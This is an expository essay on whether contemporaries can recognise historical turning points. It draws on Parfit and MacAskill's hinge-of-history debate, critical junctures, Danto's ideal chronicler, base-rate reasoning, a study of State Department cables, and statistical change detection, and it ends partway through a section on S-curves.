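# Whether a turning point in history can be recognised while it is happening, and how far to trust experts who say it is not

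## What a turning point is, and what it would mean to recognise one

A turning point in history is an event or period after which people live under different conditions than before and cannot easily go back. Historians mostly name turning points afterwards, but some writers have claimed to be living through one. The best-known in recent philosophy is the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit reasoned that science and technology had changed the world faster in the last two centuries than ever before, and would soon let people transform themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity acts wisely for the next few centuries, it will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*,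 the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) points out that Parfit's books assert the hinge claim without arguing for or against it. *Hinge of history*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky among those who endorse the claim.

Parfit's sentence raises three questions: whether the present decides more than other periods do, whether Parfit or anyone else now alive could know this, and whether what people should do depends on their knowing it. Parfit went directly from the claim to action, concluding that "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." But a period may be decisive even if nobody in it has grounds to think so, and action may make sense on a weak suspicion. MacAskill, who thinks the claim is probably false, wrote in an earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential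 time in history?* (2019), that a credence of 0.1% might still justify spending significant resources on whatever would be best if it were true.

### Transitions, critical junctures and hinges

A *transition* is the change itself, of any kind and duration. In an epidemic where cases double every week, 100 cases become about 100,000 in ten weeks, and within a few months the infection can fill the hospitals and close the schools. Nobody has to decide anything for that to happen, and the effects may or may not last.

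*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a *critical juncture*, a term from political science, as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than they were before or will be after. Normally laws, organisations, interests and habits of thought limit what even powerful people can do. At a juncture these constraints loosen for a while, and what people then choose tends to last because the new arrangement reinforces itself.

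France in the summer of 1789 fits well, and much was decided on a single day. The National Assembly and Louis XVI were at odds over who held sovereign power. On 14 July a crowd that had looted firearms elsewhere in Paris went to the Bastille, a fortress prison, to get gunpowder. They captured it in a fight that killed nearly a hundred people. The king withdrew the troops around Paris and accepted the Assembly's authority to write a constitution, and so, as the US National Endowment for the Humanities puts it, the crowd "settled the contest between the king and the people's representatives." The attackers had not intended a revolutionary act, according to the history magazine *Origins* (2014), which also repeats a famous exchange in which the king asked whether there was a rebellion and a duke replied, "No, Sire, a revolution!" The historian William Sewell, in *Logics of History* (2005), argues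 that people could see the day as a revolution in the modern sense only once it was clear that the king had yielded effective power, so the duke, if he did say this, was early.

A *hinge of history* is a period that decides, more than others, how the rest of human history goes. Industrialisation is a candidate. It took several decades even where it went fastest, and it was certainly a transition, but calling it a hinge adds the claim that how it went mattered more for everything afterwards than how other periods went. It is a poor example of a critical juncture, at least as a whole, because Capoccia and Kelemen exclude changes that slow, cumulative causes bring about. Such a cause may eventually cross a threshold and produce a rapid change, but that is a tipping point, and it need not involve a short interval in which someone's decision was especially likely to alter the result.

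Parfit sees the hinge above all as a time of danger. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill tests a different claim, that people now alive are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. This claim assumes that humanity will survive for a long time. Mogensen observes that anyone who knew it to be true would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century, whereas on Parfit's conception nothing is more urgent.

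To use any of these terms, one has to specify what is changing. Sewell holds that turning points "somehow change the structures that govern human conduct", and these structures are nested. A divorce and remarriage can transform a family while leaving the institution of marriage unchanged. Capoccia and Kelemen ask political scientists to be equally specific, since they often call a period of upheaval "critical" without saying for what. A critical juncture for a country's party system may not be one for its form of government. Much disagreement over whether "everything is changing" probably comes from people having different things in mind.

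A juncture also does not have to end in change, though scholars use the term differently. Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, define junctures as periods of significant change. Capoccia and Kelemen count a period as critical even if the old order returned, as long as change was possible and people considered it. Their example is a group of European democracies between the world wars whose leaders took decisions that helped to avert a breakdown. This second usage is better for asking whether people can recognise a juncture while they are living through it. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, describes the shift behind it as one from looking back at the path taken to looking forward, from the moment of choice, at all the paths then open. People at the time can sometimes see that the usual constraints have loosened, but it is harder for them to see whether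 their choices will have lasting effects.

### Pivotal times and influential times

MacAskill wanted a definition that would help people decide whether to spend money on good causes now or invest it for others to spend later. On his definition, a time is more *influential* the more expected good a unit of resources can do when spent directly. ("Expected" means that each possible result is weighted by its probability.) What people at the time can know therefore matters. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but was in no position to know it. That person lived at a *pivotal* time, one at which somebody could change the future greatly, but not at an influential one, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into large expected value.

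MacAskill also imagines the reverse case, in which someone in 1910 knows what Hitler will go on to do and has the chance to discourage him from entering politics, but does not take it. This person changes nothing but still counts as highly influential, because the definition concerns what a person can do, whether or not they do it.

A simple example shows the value of knowledge. Suppose that using a resource rightly yields 1 unit of good and using it wrongly yields none. A person with a 60% chance of choosing rightly can expect 0.6 units, while a better-informed successor with an 80% chance can expect 0.8. MacAskill concludes that the first person should pass the resource on, and should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to do so. By the same arithmetic, if twice as much is at stake at some other moment but people then have only a 20% chance of choosing rightly, they can expect 0.4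 units. That moment is more pivotal than the first person's because more is at stake, but less influential because the expected good is lower.

Being able to recognise the moment is therefore part of what makes it influential. MacAskill concedes in his 2019 essay that the definition combines how pivotal a time is with how much people can do about it. So a person who denies that the present is especially influential may mean that little is at stake, or that a great deal is at stake but nobody knows what to do about it.

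Mogensen doubts that ignorance belongs in the definition. On this view, people who lack knowledge may still be able to do just as much good in expectation, without knowing how much they can do. Whether this is right depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate the expected good. MacAskill says that they are "our own", yet counts past people's ignorance against their influence, and these positions are hard to reconcile. Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have chosen, by their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then valuing that choice by present-day probabilities. The hunter-gatherer would again have little influence, which is sensible because only luck would have led such a person to the right act.

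### False alarms, misses and base rates

To recognise a turning point, a person has to judge that one is under way or near, be right, and have grounds for the judgement at the time, so a lucky guess does not count. The person does not need to be certain, and what matters in practice is how probable the evidence makes a turning point.

A smoke alarm can sound for burnt toast, which is a *false alarm*, or stay silent in a fire, which is a *miss*. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. People who watch for transitions face the same trade-off. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comparable periods contain a transition. That 1% is the *base rate*, which is how often something is true across all comparable cases, before one looks at the evidence in a particular case. Suppose also that observers raise the alarm whenever they see a certain sign, which appears in 9 of the 10 periods with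 a transition and in 99 of the 990 without one. These invented figures show how the four possible outcomes are related.

| | A transition comes | No transition comes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct warning: 9 periods | False alarm: 99 periods |
| Calm | Miss: 1 period | Justified calm: 891 periods |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms are correct, or one in twelve, even though the sign appears in 90% of the periods with a transition and in only 10% of those without one. Transitions are so rare in this example that a 10% error rate among the many periods without one produces most of the alarms.

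Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table. It is simplest in terms of odds, that is, the chance that something is true set against the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio*, or Bayes factor, is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The sign is nine times as probable with a transition as without one (90% against 10%), so seeing it raises the odds to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. If the sign is absent, the ratio is one ninth and the odds fall to 1 to 891. A second sign of equal strength would raise the probability from 8% to 45%, provided it does not just repeat the first. Evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, however striking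 it is.

MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has, on reasonable assumptions, a Bayes factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". Even decisive evidence can leave a claim improbable. In the 2019 essay, MacAskill starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 that this is the most influential century, and a factor of 100 raises it to only 1 in 1,000.

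In the table, whether a transition happens doesn't depend on whether anyone warns of it, but in history a warning can lead people to prevent what it warned of. If someone warned that democracy would fall in a country where it survived the interwar years, the warning would look like a false alarm in hindsight, though it might have accurately described a near miss. Anyone who counts past alarms to find out how often they were wrong will therefore mistake some warnings of real danger for false alarms.

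### Four forms of expert reassurance

An *expert reassurance* is a statement by recognised experts that a transition others fear or predict is impossible, distant, small or under control. It belongs in the lower row of the table, and is either justified calm or a miss. These four claims depend on different kinds of knowledge, as the example of a town below a volcano may show.

A geologist may tell the town that the volcano is extinct, meaning that an eruption *cannot happen*. This is a claim about mechanisms. It is false if some mechanism exists that the geologist does not know of or has wrongly ruled out, and a single eruption is enough to refute it.

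The geologist may instead accept that the volcano will erupt but say that the eruption is *far off*, centuries away. In that case, the geologist can understand the mechanism perfectly and still be wrong about the pace. This error is hard to catch early. Each quiet year seems to support the forecast, but someone who expected an eruption in thirty years would also have predicted a quiet year, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

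A third possibility is that the eruption *will be small*. The geologist may be right about the timing but wrong about the scale, perhaps because the estimate relies on a record too short to include a large eruption.

Finally, officials may say that the danger is *under control*, because instruments will give warning and the roads out are clear. This claim is mostly about people, so it can be false even when every statement about the volcano is correct. It can also stop being true within months, and residents who believe it may help make it false if they stop going to evacuation drills.

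## Whether contemporaries can tell what will prove historic

Anyone who calls an event historic while it is happening is in effect predicting that later historians will find it significant. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested how accurate such predictions are in *Predicting history*, using almost two million diplomatic messages. They took their question from the American philosopher Arthur Danto, who argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that nobody, however well informed, can know an event's significance at the time.

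### Danto's ideal chronicler

Danto imagines a chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. In 1618 this chronicler records that rebels in Prague threw royal officials out of a castle window and that fighting followed. But the chronicler cannot write that the Thirty Years War has begun, because nobody knows yet how long the war will last. The chronicler also cannot record Isaac Newton's birth, on the day it happens, as the birth of a great scientist.

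Danto calls a sentence such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" a *narrative sentence*. It refers to two events at different times, here the beginning and the end of the war, but describes only the earlier one. Historians cannot do without such sentences, in Danto's view, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. To state the historical significance of an event is to connect it with later events, which takes a narrative sentence.
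2. A narrative sentence is true only if the later event happens.
3. The chronicler knows everything up to the present moment and nothing after it.
4. So the chronicler cannot know the historical significance of an event when it happens.

The first premise is plausible for turning points. People call an event a turning point because of what came after it, whereas a massacre matters to its victims whatever follows. Risi and colleagues observe that a chronicler in July 1789 would have had to foresee both the course of the French Revolution and a lasting change in ideas about sovereignty to grasp what the storming of the Bastille would mean.

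The third premise is easier to doubt, since a chronicler who knew that much about the present might be able to work out some of the future. Danto has two arguments against this, and Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, finds neither strong enough. The first is that statements about the future are not yet true or false, so nobody can know them to be true. Haddock replies that Danto assumes this without arguing for it. On another view, someone who said in December 1980 that Argentina would invade the Falkland Islands was already saying something true, because Argentina later did. Van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), adds that Danto confused grammar with meaning. "The Thirty Years War begins" is in the present tense, but only a person speaking after the war can use it correctly, so in meaning it is a statement about the past and is simply true or false. This correction improves Danto's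 theory of truth but does not help a chronicler writing in 1618.

Danto's second argument is that historical foreknowledge is self-defeating. If people knew what later historians would say about them, they could act to make it false, and then it would not have been knowledge. Haddock agrees that a belief somebody could easily have made false is not knowledge, even if it turns out to be true. Someone who correctly expects a minister to resign on Friday does not know it if the minister almost resigned on Thursday. But nobody can easily change everything that lies ahead, so the argument rules out only some foreknowledge. Haddock would rather examine the basis of each person's claim to know where history is going.

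Haddock also points out that the chronicler's ignorance affects only the latest entries. By 1648 the chronicle contains both the beginning and the end of the war, and a reader could connect them. Danto has therefore found a delay, and its length varies. The Thirty Years War could not be given its full name for thirty years, but within days of the storming of the Bastille, people in France regarded it as a legitimate act of popular revolution.

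The chronicler can also record what people are trying to do. As van den Akker explains, "Jones is planting a rose" can be true even if no rose ever comes up, but nobody can say "Jones is planting a prize-winning rose" until the rose has won a prize. Frederick, the ruler of the Palatinate, sought the crown of Bohemia, lost it, and spent years raising money and alliances to get it back. A well-informed contemporary could have recorded all of that as it happened, but nobody could have recorded the part these efforts would play in the Thirty Years War, which Frederick neither intended nor foresaw. Similarly, people who say they are making a revolution may be right about what they are attempting.

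### Missing facts and missing concepts

A recent philosophical paper, *What did Danto show?*, distinguishes two reasons why even a perfectly informed observer can miss the significance of an event. One is that the facts that would settle its significance do not exist yet. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, part of an animal population splits off. Whether this is the start of a new species depends on many generations still to come, so nobody can identify it as such at the time.

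The other reason is that the observer lacks the concept needed to interpret the evidence. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent many hours in a Welsh valley looking for fossils. Neither noticed the scored rocks and moraines that glaciers had left all around them. Darwin wrote later that "a house burnt down by fire did not tell its story more plainly" than the valley did. The evidence was complete, and a visitor who knew what glaciers do could have understood it on the spot.

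Danto discusses only the first reason. According to the paper, his argument identifies a real limit, but one with almost no practical importance. In the cases Danto describes, more information about the present does not help explain the event, because the missing part lies in the future. But everybody already knows that an explanation that depends on the outcome has to wait for it, and that new ideas may overturn present ones. Biologists and astronomers face the same limit, so it is not special to history.

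This seems right about explanation, but the paper leaves prediction aside on the ground that historians do not usually aim at it. People deciding what to do during a possible turning point do try to predict, and how much they can find out beforehand matters a good deal to them. The two reasons also call for different responses. Research could have revealed the glaciers in 1831, and eventually did, but no research in 1618 could have revealed how long the war would last.

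### Probability and open choices

An obvious reply to Danto is that people can have good grounds for thinking something probable without knowing it. "Thirty years" is an unusually exacting description, but the chronicler of 1618 could have put a probability on the war's lasting more than ten years or spreading beyond Bohemia. *What did Danto show?* quotes the philosopher Louis Mink, who noted that people may predict that a famine will lead to migration, but not how many will leave, when, or where they will go. Mink thought that every event may be predictable under some description, but that there are always others under which it is not. Danto's argument therefore allows that a contemporary could judge, with reason, that a period will probably have large and lasting effects of some kind, though it does not show that contemporaries judge this well.

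How far Danto's argument applies to critical junctures depends on how they are defined. The *Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* defines them by their results, as episodes "that generate an enduring legacy". Danto's argument applies in full to junctures in this sense, because nobody can observe such a legacy in advance. But Capoccia and Kelemen, who also count near misses, rely heavily on how open the choices were, and people at the time can have evidence about that.

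Their main example is Germany in January 1933, the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor, as the historian Henry Ashby Turner reconstructed them. By then a return to full democracy was no longer possible, but a military regime was. The army was strong enough to keep order and push the Nazis to the margins, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. Turner concluded from the documents that the dozen or so people who controlled the decision were free to choose. They could know that they had alternatives without knowing what would follow. If they had chosen military rule, the month would have been just as open and would still have counted as critical.

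The objection succeeds only in part, because the choice must also have lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen suggest judging how critical a juncture was by how far it raised the probability of the outcome and how long its effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. A decision that raises the probability from 10% to 60% years before the outcome may be more critical than one that raises it from 90% to 95% a few hours before. In the German case, the effects lasted twelve years and the juncture one month. A contemporary can try to estimate the change in probability from the available options, but how long the effects last depends on later events, as Danto would expect.

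People can know that they are free to choose without knowing that the choice is important. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1958, allowed national courts to ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested the provision, and the negotiators might easily have left it out. The governments that agreed to it knew that they could have decided differently, but they had no idea that it was important. National judges then sent the European court a stream of cases, from which it built up a body of law. Over the following decades, this helped turn the treaties into something close to a constitution.

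Earlier cases can sometimes help contemporaries judge what will prove historic. When similar junctures occur in several countries, people facing a later one may know how the earlier ones ended and adjust their behaviour. A democratic government confronted by a fascist party in the 1930s, for example, could look at countries where such a party had already won. Capoccia and Kelemen see this as a difficulty because it means the cases are not independent of one another, but it gives the people concerned an advantage that nobody has at the first juncture of its kind.

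### Two million diplomatic cables

The US State Department began storing its cables, the messages between Washington and its posts abroad, electronically in 1973. Risi and colleagues collected 1,952,029 of them from 1973 to 1979. Most concern routine business such as officials' travel schedules and embassy receptions. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of these cables for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series that by law must give a thorough, accurate and reliable account of the country's foreign policy. The researchers count these 1,723 cables, 0.09% of the total, as historic.

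To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, they scored it from its labels. Diplomats had marked some cables as secret or urgent, others as administrative, and a few as "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see them. Historians familiar with the period read hundreds of cables and gave 22 such features positive or negative weights. A cable's score is the sum of the weights of its features.

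The score does carry information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concern the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution, the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia and the civil war in El Salvador. But the score becomes less useful as the number of unimportant cables to search through grows. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged cables that are historic) and *recall* (the share of historic cables that are flagged). It is 1 for a perfect sorter and close to 0 for a useless one. Using the same labels throughout, they got an F1 score of 0.86 when they mixed the historic cables with an equal number of others, 0.33 with 50 others for each historic cable, 0.24 with 100, and 0.05 in the complete collection.

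The researchers then approximated Danto's chronicler with a machine-learning program. They gave it all the labels, along with 500 topics that another program had extracted from the texts. They trained it on the cables of 1973 to 1978 to learn which features went with later selection by the historians, then tested it on the cables of 1979. It had an advantage over any real observer in 1979, because it learned from choices the historians made decades later.

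In 1979 there were 321,654 cables, 168 of them historic. For each method, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 score.

| | Historic cables caught | False alarms | Historic cables missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from diplomats' labels | 17 | 753 | 151 | 2.2% | 10% |
| Machine-learning program | 27 | 173 | 141 | 13.5% | 16% |

Of the 321,654 cables, 168 were historic, a base rate of about 0.05%. With their labels, the diplomats flagged 17 of the historic cables, about 10%, and 753 of the 321,486 others, about 0.23%. A flag was therefore about 43 times as probable on a historic cable as on any other. But because historic cables were so rare, only 17 of the 770 flagged cables, about 2.2%, were historic.

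The reason is the same as in the invented example of the 1,000 periods: even 0.23% of more than 320,000 ordinary cables is hundreds of false alarms. The likelihood ratio would have to be about 1,900 for a flagged cable to be as likely historic as not. The machine-learning program reached about 300, so the odds that a flagged cable is historic are 1 to 6.4.

The absence of a flag was much less informative. Because 90% of the historic cables had no flag, an unflagged cable's odds of being historic were 1 to 2,124, only about a tenth lower than before anyone looked at its labels. A person who concluded that a cable did not matter because no diplomat had marked it as important would nearly always have been right, but almost entirely because so few cables were historic.

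This depends on where the cut-off lies. According to Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), the researchers also tuned their program to miss fewer historic cables, and it then discarded 96% of all cables while keeping 80% of the historic ones. If the same shares held in 1979, it would have left about 12,900 cables to read, of which some 134, or about one in a hundred, were historic. But the odds that a discarded cable was historic would have fallen to about a fifth of what they were before the program ran, so a discard would have been some evidence that a cable was not historic.

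### What the diplomats flagged and what they missed

Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in the many false positives, and compared them to sports fans' claims that a game is one for the history books. But the diplomats had reason to treat the 25 highest-scoring false alarms with care, since almost all were secret and the top two reported highly sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Labelling a message to control who may read it is a decision about handling, and only indirectly a forecast of what historians will think, so the score probably makes the diplomats look worse at forecasting than they were.

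The precision figures are also harsh because several cables may report the same negotiation, and the official historians had no need to print them all. When Risi and colleagues read the 200 cables that their program had flagged, they found that 83 of the 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as the correct ones. If all 83 count as correct, precision rises from 13.5% to 55%. The researchers made no such count for the diplomats' 753 false alarms, but eight of the ten top cables were on major events, so some of the false alarms were surely about the right subject too. Contemporaries seem to have been better at recognising important events than at picking out the documents that historians would later print. The clearest case is the Iranian Revolution, which diplomats treated as momentous, as historians do, though a high score on a cable about it does not mean that anyone had seen it coming.

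Only three historic cables appear on both lists of successes, so the labels and the program together caught 41 of the 168 and missed 127. Among the cables that the historians chose, one of those the program rated lowest was part of a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and administrative, and the volumes for these years contain no other cable like it, so the program had no similar example to train on. Scholars now see it as a sign of an important moment in the history of gay rights. Reading the political cables more carefully would hardly have helped anyone find it. The case is more like Darwin's valley than like the length of a war, because the State Department of the 1970s did not see the subject as part of the history of foreign policy at all.

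The study has limits of its own. It uses cables as a proxy for events, although one event can fill many cables and one cable can mention several events. The official selection is also a judgement. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the selection was up to a few historians, and historians with other interests would have chosen differently. The study covers only seven years of one country's diplomacy, and its main test covers one of those years. The exact figures are therefore unlikely to apply to other kinds of event. Precision should still fall as the number of ordinary cases grows, because that follows from arithmetic.

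Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but their results support a weaker claim. Danto's argument is about certainty over a single event, and it would hold even if contemporaries judged probabilities perfectly. In the study, both contemporaries and machines could pick out cables that were much more likely than average to prove historic, but the odds were seldom high enough to be confident about any one cable.

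### Whether the signs were there at all

After a surprise, inquiries often find that the warnings were already in the files, a pattern the political scientist James Wirtz calls the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". Analysts had overlooked the signal in the noise, as the historian Roberta Wohlstetter said of Pearl Harbor, or had failed to "connect the dots", a phrase that became prominent after 11 September 2001. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, suspected that hindsight produces much of this pattern, and checked State Department cables to see whether warning signs were more common before a surprise than at other times.

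The researchers studied two events that many writers count as failures of American intelligence, the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. After removing duplicates and unreadable texts, they had about 31,000 cables on Iran and 14,000 on Afghanistan, going back to 1973. They used the calm years up to the mid-1970s for comparison.

To find cables that stood out, the researchers used a language model to turn each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They then looked for *outliers*, cables unlike the rest within each 90-day window. Since the result depends on how strict the procedure is, they ran it with nine settings and kept the cables that were outliers in at least three of the runs.

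Some outliers look like warnings. One from 1978 relays a report that Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who later led the revolution, was getting arms from Libya. But similar outliers appear in the calm years. Cables from 1973 and 1976 describe student unrest in Iran, and others from 1974 and 1975 describe an unstable government in Kabul and growing Soviet influence over the Afghan army. No upheaval followed at the time, and analysts who raised no alarm were right. Other outliers had nothing to do with politics, including one about the dried apricot trade. Outliers were slightly more common in the first half of the whole period than in the second.

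To look for patterns across cables, the researchers averaged each month's cables, measured how widely they were spread, and looked for abrupt changes in either measure. In the Afghan cables, these shifts became more frequent towards 1979. In the Iranian cables, they appeared from late 1977, around the time that public protest was growing. But the shifts were not exceptionally large compared with earlier ones, so an analyst watching for them would have had little reason to treat the last few as special.

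A sign that is as common in calm years as before a revolution has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that a revolution is coming. Kern and colleagues confusingly say that finding equally many signs before successes and failures would support the First Law, since the signs would then always be available. Judged by likelihood ratio, their results count against the First Law, at least for this kind of sign. An unusual cable was no evidence of a coming upheaval, and a cluster of shifts was weak evidence at best.

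The method measures how unusual a text is, but doesn't account for its credibility or who sent it. An experienced reader might have learned more from the Libyan report than from the text about apricots. Intelligence analysts also had secret sources that are not in this archive. The researchers ran no formal statistical tests because they could not date the change from a period of success to one of failure. The study therefore does not rule out that better warnings existed, but anyone who claims they did would need to show that similar warnings were rarer in the calm years.

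In May 1977 the State Department judged the Shah of Iran to be stronger at home than at any time in his 26 years of rule, and a few months later the CIA expected no radical change in Iranian political behaviour in the near future. Deadly protests began in January 1978. On 9 November the US ambassador sent a telegram, "Thinking the Unthinkable", which discussed the possibility that the Shah would fall. The Shah left the country ten weeks later. The ambassador had recognised the turning point while it was happening, but by then Washington had little attention or capacity to act on his message.

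Afghanistan was a different case, and participants still disagree about whether analysts failed to foresee the Soviet invasion. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, has called the growing Soviet involvement a crisis foreseen well in advance. Douglas MacEachin, another former CIA official, counts it as a failure, because the size of the invasion took policymakers by surprise. Both can be right, because analysts had expected the Soviet Union to intervene by degrees, and it sent more than 30,000 troops at once. They had predicted the event if it is described as a Soviet intervention, but not if it is described as a sudden, large invasion, much as Mink would have expected.

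The Soviet leadership did not decide to invade Afghanistan until December 1979. Even an observer who could read every file and know what every official in Moscow was thinking that autumn would have found worry, plans and disagreement, but no decision. Nobody, including the Soviet leaders, could then have given more than a probability of invasion.

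## How long it takes to tell a new trend from noise

Some transitions, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, begin on a particular date, but many are changes in a rate. An economy that used to grow by 2% a year starts to grow by 3%, or a disease that was dying out starts to spread. Yearly figures also go up and down for other reasons, so the first few after such a change look much like the ones before it. The *detection delay* is the time between a real change and when data can show it with a tolerable rate of false alarms. Statisticians have worked out roughly how short this delay can be.

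### The cumulative-sum test

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the standard method, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM test, which came out of industrial quality control in the 1950s. It works as follows:

1. Specify how the observations are distributed before the change and how they would be distributed after it.
2. For each new observation, take the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The result is positive if the observation is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before.
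3. Add this number to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Taking logarithms lets us add the likelihood ratios of independent observations instead of multiplying them, which is easier. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that later evidence would first have to cancel. The total fluctuates near zero before the change and tends to climb afterwards.

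A higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait to detect a real change. Xie and colleagues simulated a series whose mean rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounded 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, there would have been a false alarm at observation 112, long before the change.

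To keep false alarms to at most one in every 100 observations on average, it is enough to wait until the combined likelihood ratio reaches 100, which means a threshold of ln 100, or 4.6. After the change, the total climbs at an average rate that depends on how different the two distributions are. The delay is therefore roughly

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

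The "information" is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation made after the change, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If only the mean of a normal distribution changes, the information equals the squared shift divided by twice the variance. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the mathematician Gary Lorden's work, describes his proof that when false alarms must be rare, no other test has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay.

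### A 37-year delay

Suppose an economy's average growth rises from 2% a year to 3%, and annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each year's figure provides 1² ÷ (2 × 2²) = 0.125 units of information about the change. If people will tolerate one false alarm every 100 years, the delay in detecting the change is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, divided by 0.125, or about 37 years.

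In this case the test amounts to adding up how far each year's growth exceeds 2.5%, the midpoint between the old and new averages, until the total reaches 18.4 points. The new trend adds only half a point to the total in an average year, while ordinary fluctuations of 2 points push it up and down.

The estimate is on the long side. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that a threshold of ln 100 is enough for the required rate of false alarms but can be stricter than necessary. In this example, it produces less than one false alarm in a thousand years. Someone who accepted one false alarm per century could stop at about 9 points, with an average delay of around 15 years. In either case, people would spend a good part of their working lives in the new era before they could detect it from the growth figures.

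If growth jumps to 10% instead, the shift is eight times as large and each observation carries 64 times as much information. The formula gives a delay of about half a year, which means one or two observations in annual data. The first year's figure would set off the alarm about four times in five.

People recognise slow transitions late, and they recognise fast ones almost at once but have little time to act. After 37 years of 3% annual growth, the economy is 43% larger than it would have been at 2%, and much may have become hard to reverse. At 10% it doubles in just over seven years, so a government that needs five years to pass and carry out a reform has little time to spare, even if it notices the change immediately.

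The formula applies to an abrupt, lasting change between two known distributions, with independent observations. Real growth figures fit these conditions poorly because one bad year often follows another, statisticians revise the numbers, and nobody knows the new average beforehand. Xie and colleagues describe versions of the test for dependent data and for shifts of unknown size, but an observer who has to estimate the size of the change usually waits longer. Watching a second series as well as growth can shorten the delay considerably if that series responds more strongly to the same change.

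### What the classical economists saw

The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), calls the Industrial Revolution "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". An ordinary English person in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear of one at home that later generations would consider more important. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the great economists of the period, were equally unaware of it and dismissed the possibility of such a change.

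The classical economists had noticed that economies grow. *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* describes how they attributed growth to the division of labour, the accumulation of capital and a rising population. But they expected growth to create its own obstacles and end in a "stationary state". As Wrigley reconstructs their argument, production needs labour, capital and land, and the supply of land is fixed. Land provided food, wool, leather and timber, and even iron depended on it, because smelters burned charcoal. To produce more, people had to farm worse land or work the existing land harder, so the returns to labour and capital would fall until growth stopped. Better techniques could postpone this but not prevent it. Ricardo thought the outcome was "rendered permanent by the laws of nature".

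In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Wrigley calls this "an excellent reason" for ruling out prolonged growth. Earlier periods of industrial advance had indeed ended this way, notably in the Netherlands, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's book.

The economists overlooked coal, which stores the energy of plants that grew millions of years ago and so takes up almost no farmland. By Wrigley's figures, coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half in the first decade of the 1700s, 79% a century later and 92% in the 1850s. When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, coal already supplied well over half. Producing the iron output of the mid-nineteenth century with charcoal would have required covering all of Britain with woodland.

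Slow growth and noisy data explain part of the economists' failure. Wrigley describes the pace of change as "more often measured than hectic", and many indicators rose faster after 1850 than before. Nobody then published annual figures for national income, and good and bad harvests would have made such figures vary widely from year to year. If the standard deviation in the example were 4 points instead of 2, it would take almost 150 years, rather than 37, to tell the new trend from noise.

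But a better test for changes in growth would not have helped much with coal. Consumption per head roughly doubled every half-century for three hundred years, so there was little change in the growth rate to detect. The important fact was how much coal the country used compared with the fuel its woods could have supplied. To appreciate that, someone had to think of energy as the limit on production. Darwin, similarly, had the evidence in view in the Welsh valley but lacked the concept.

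Smith, who died in 1790, had another reason for missing the change. For a long time coal provided only heat, while people and animals still did most mechanical work and needed food and fodder from the land. Only a good steam engine could turn the heat into motion, and engines improved slowly. Wrigley thinks Karl Marx's generation was the first to appreciate fully what had happened. Other historians put more weight on law, institutions or science, and if they are right, the coal figures were a weaker sign than Wrigley suggests.

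### Exponential growth and S-curves

The classical economists expected growth to follow what is now called an S-curve: it speeds up, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current size ÷ ceiling)

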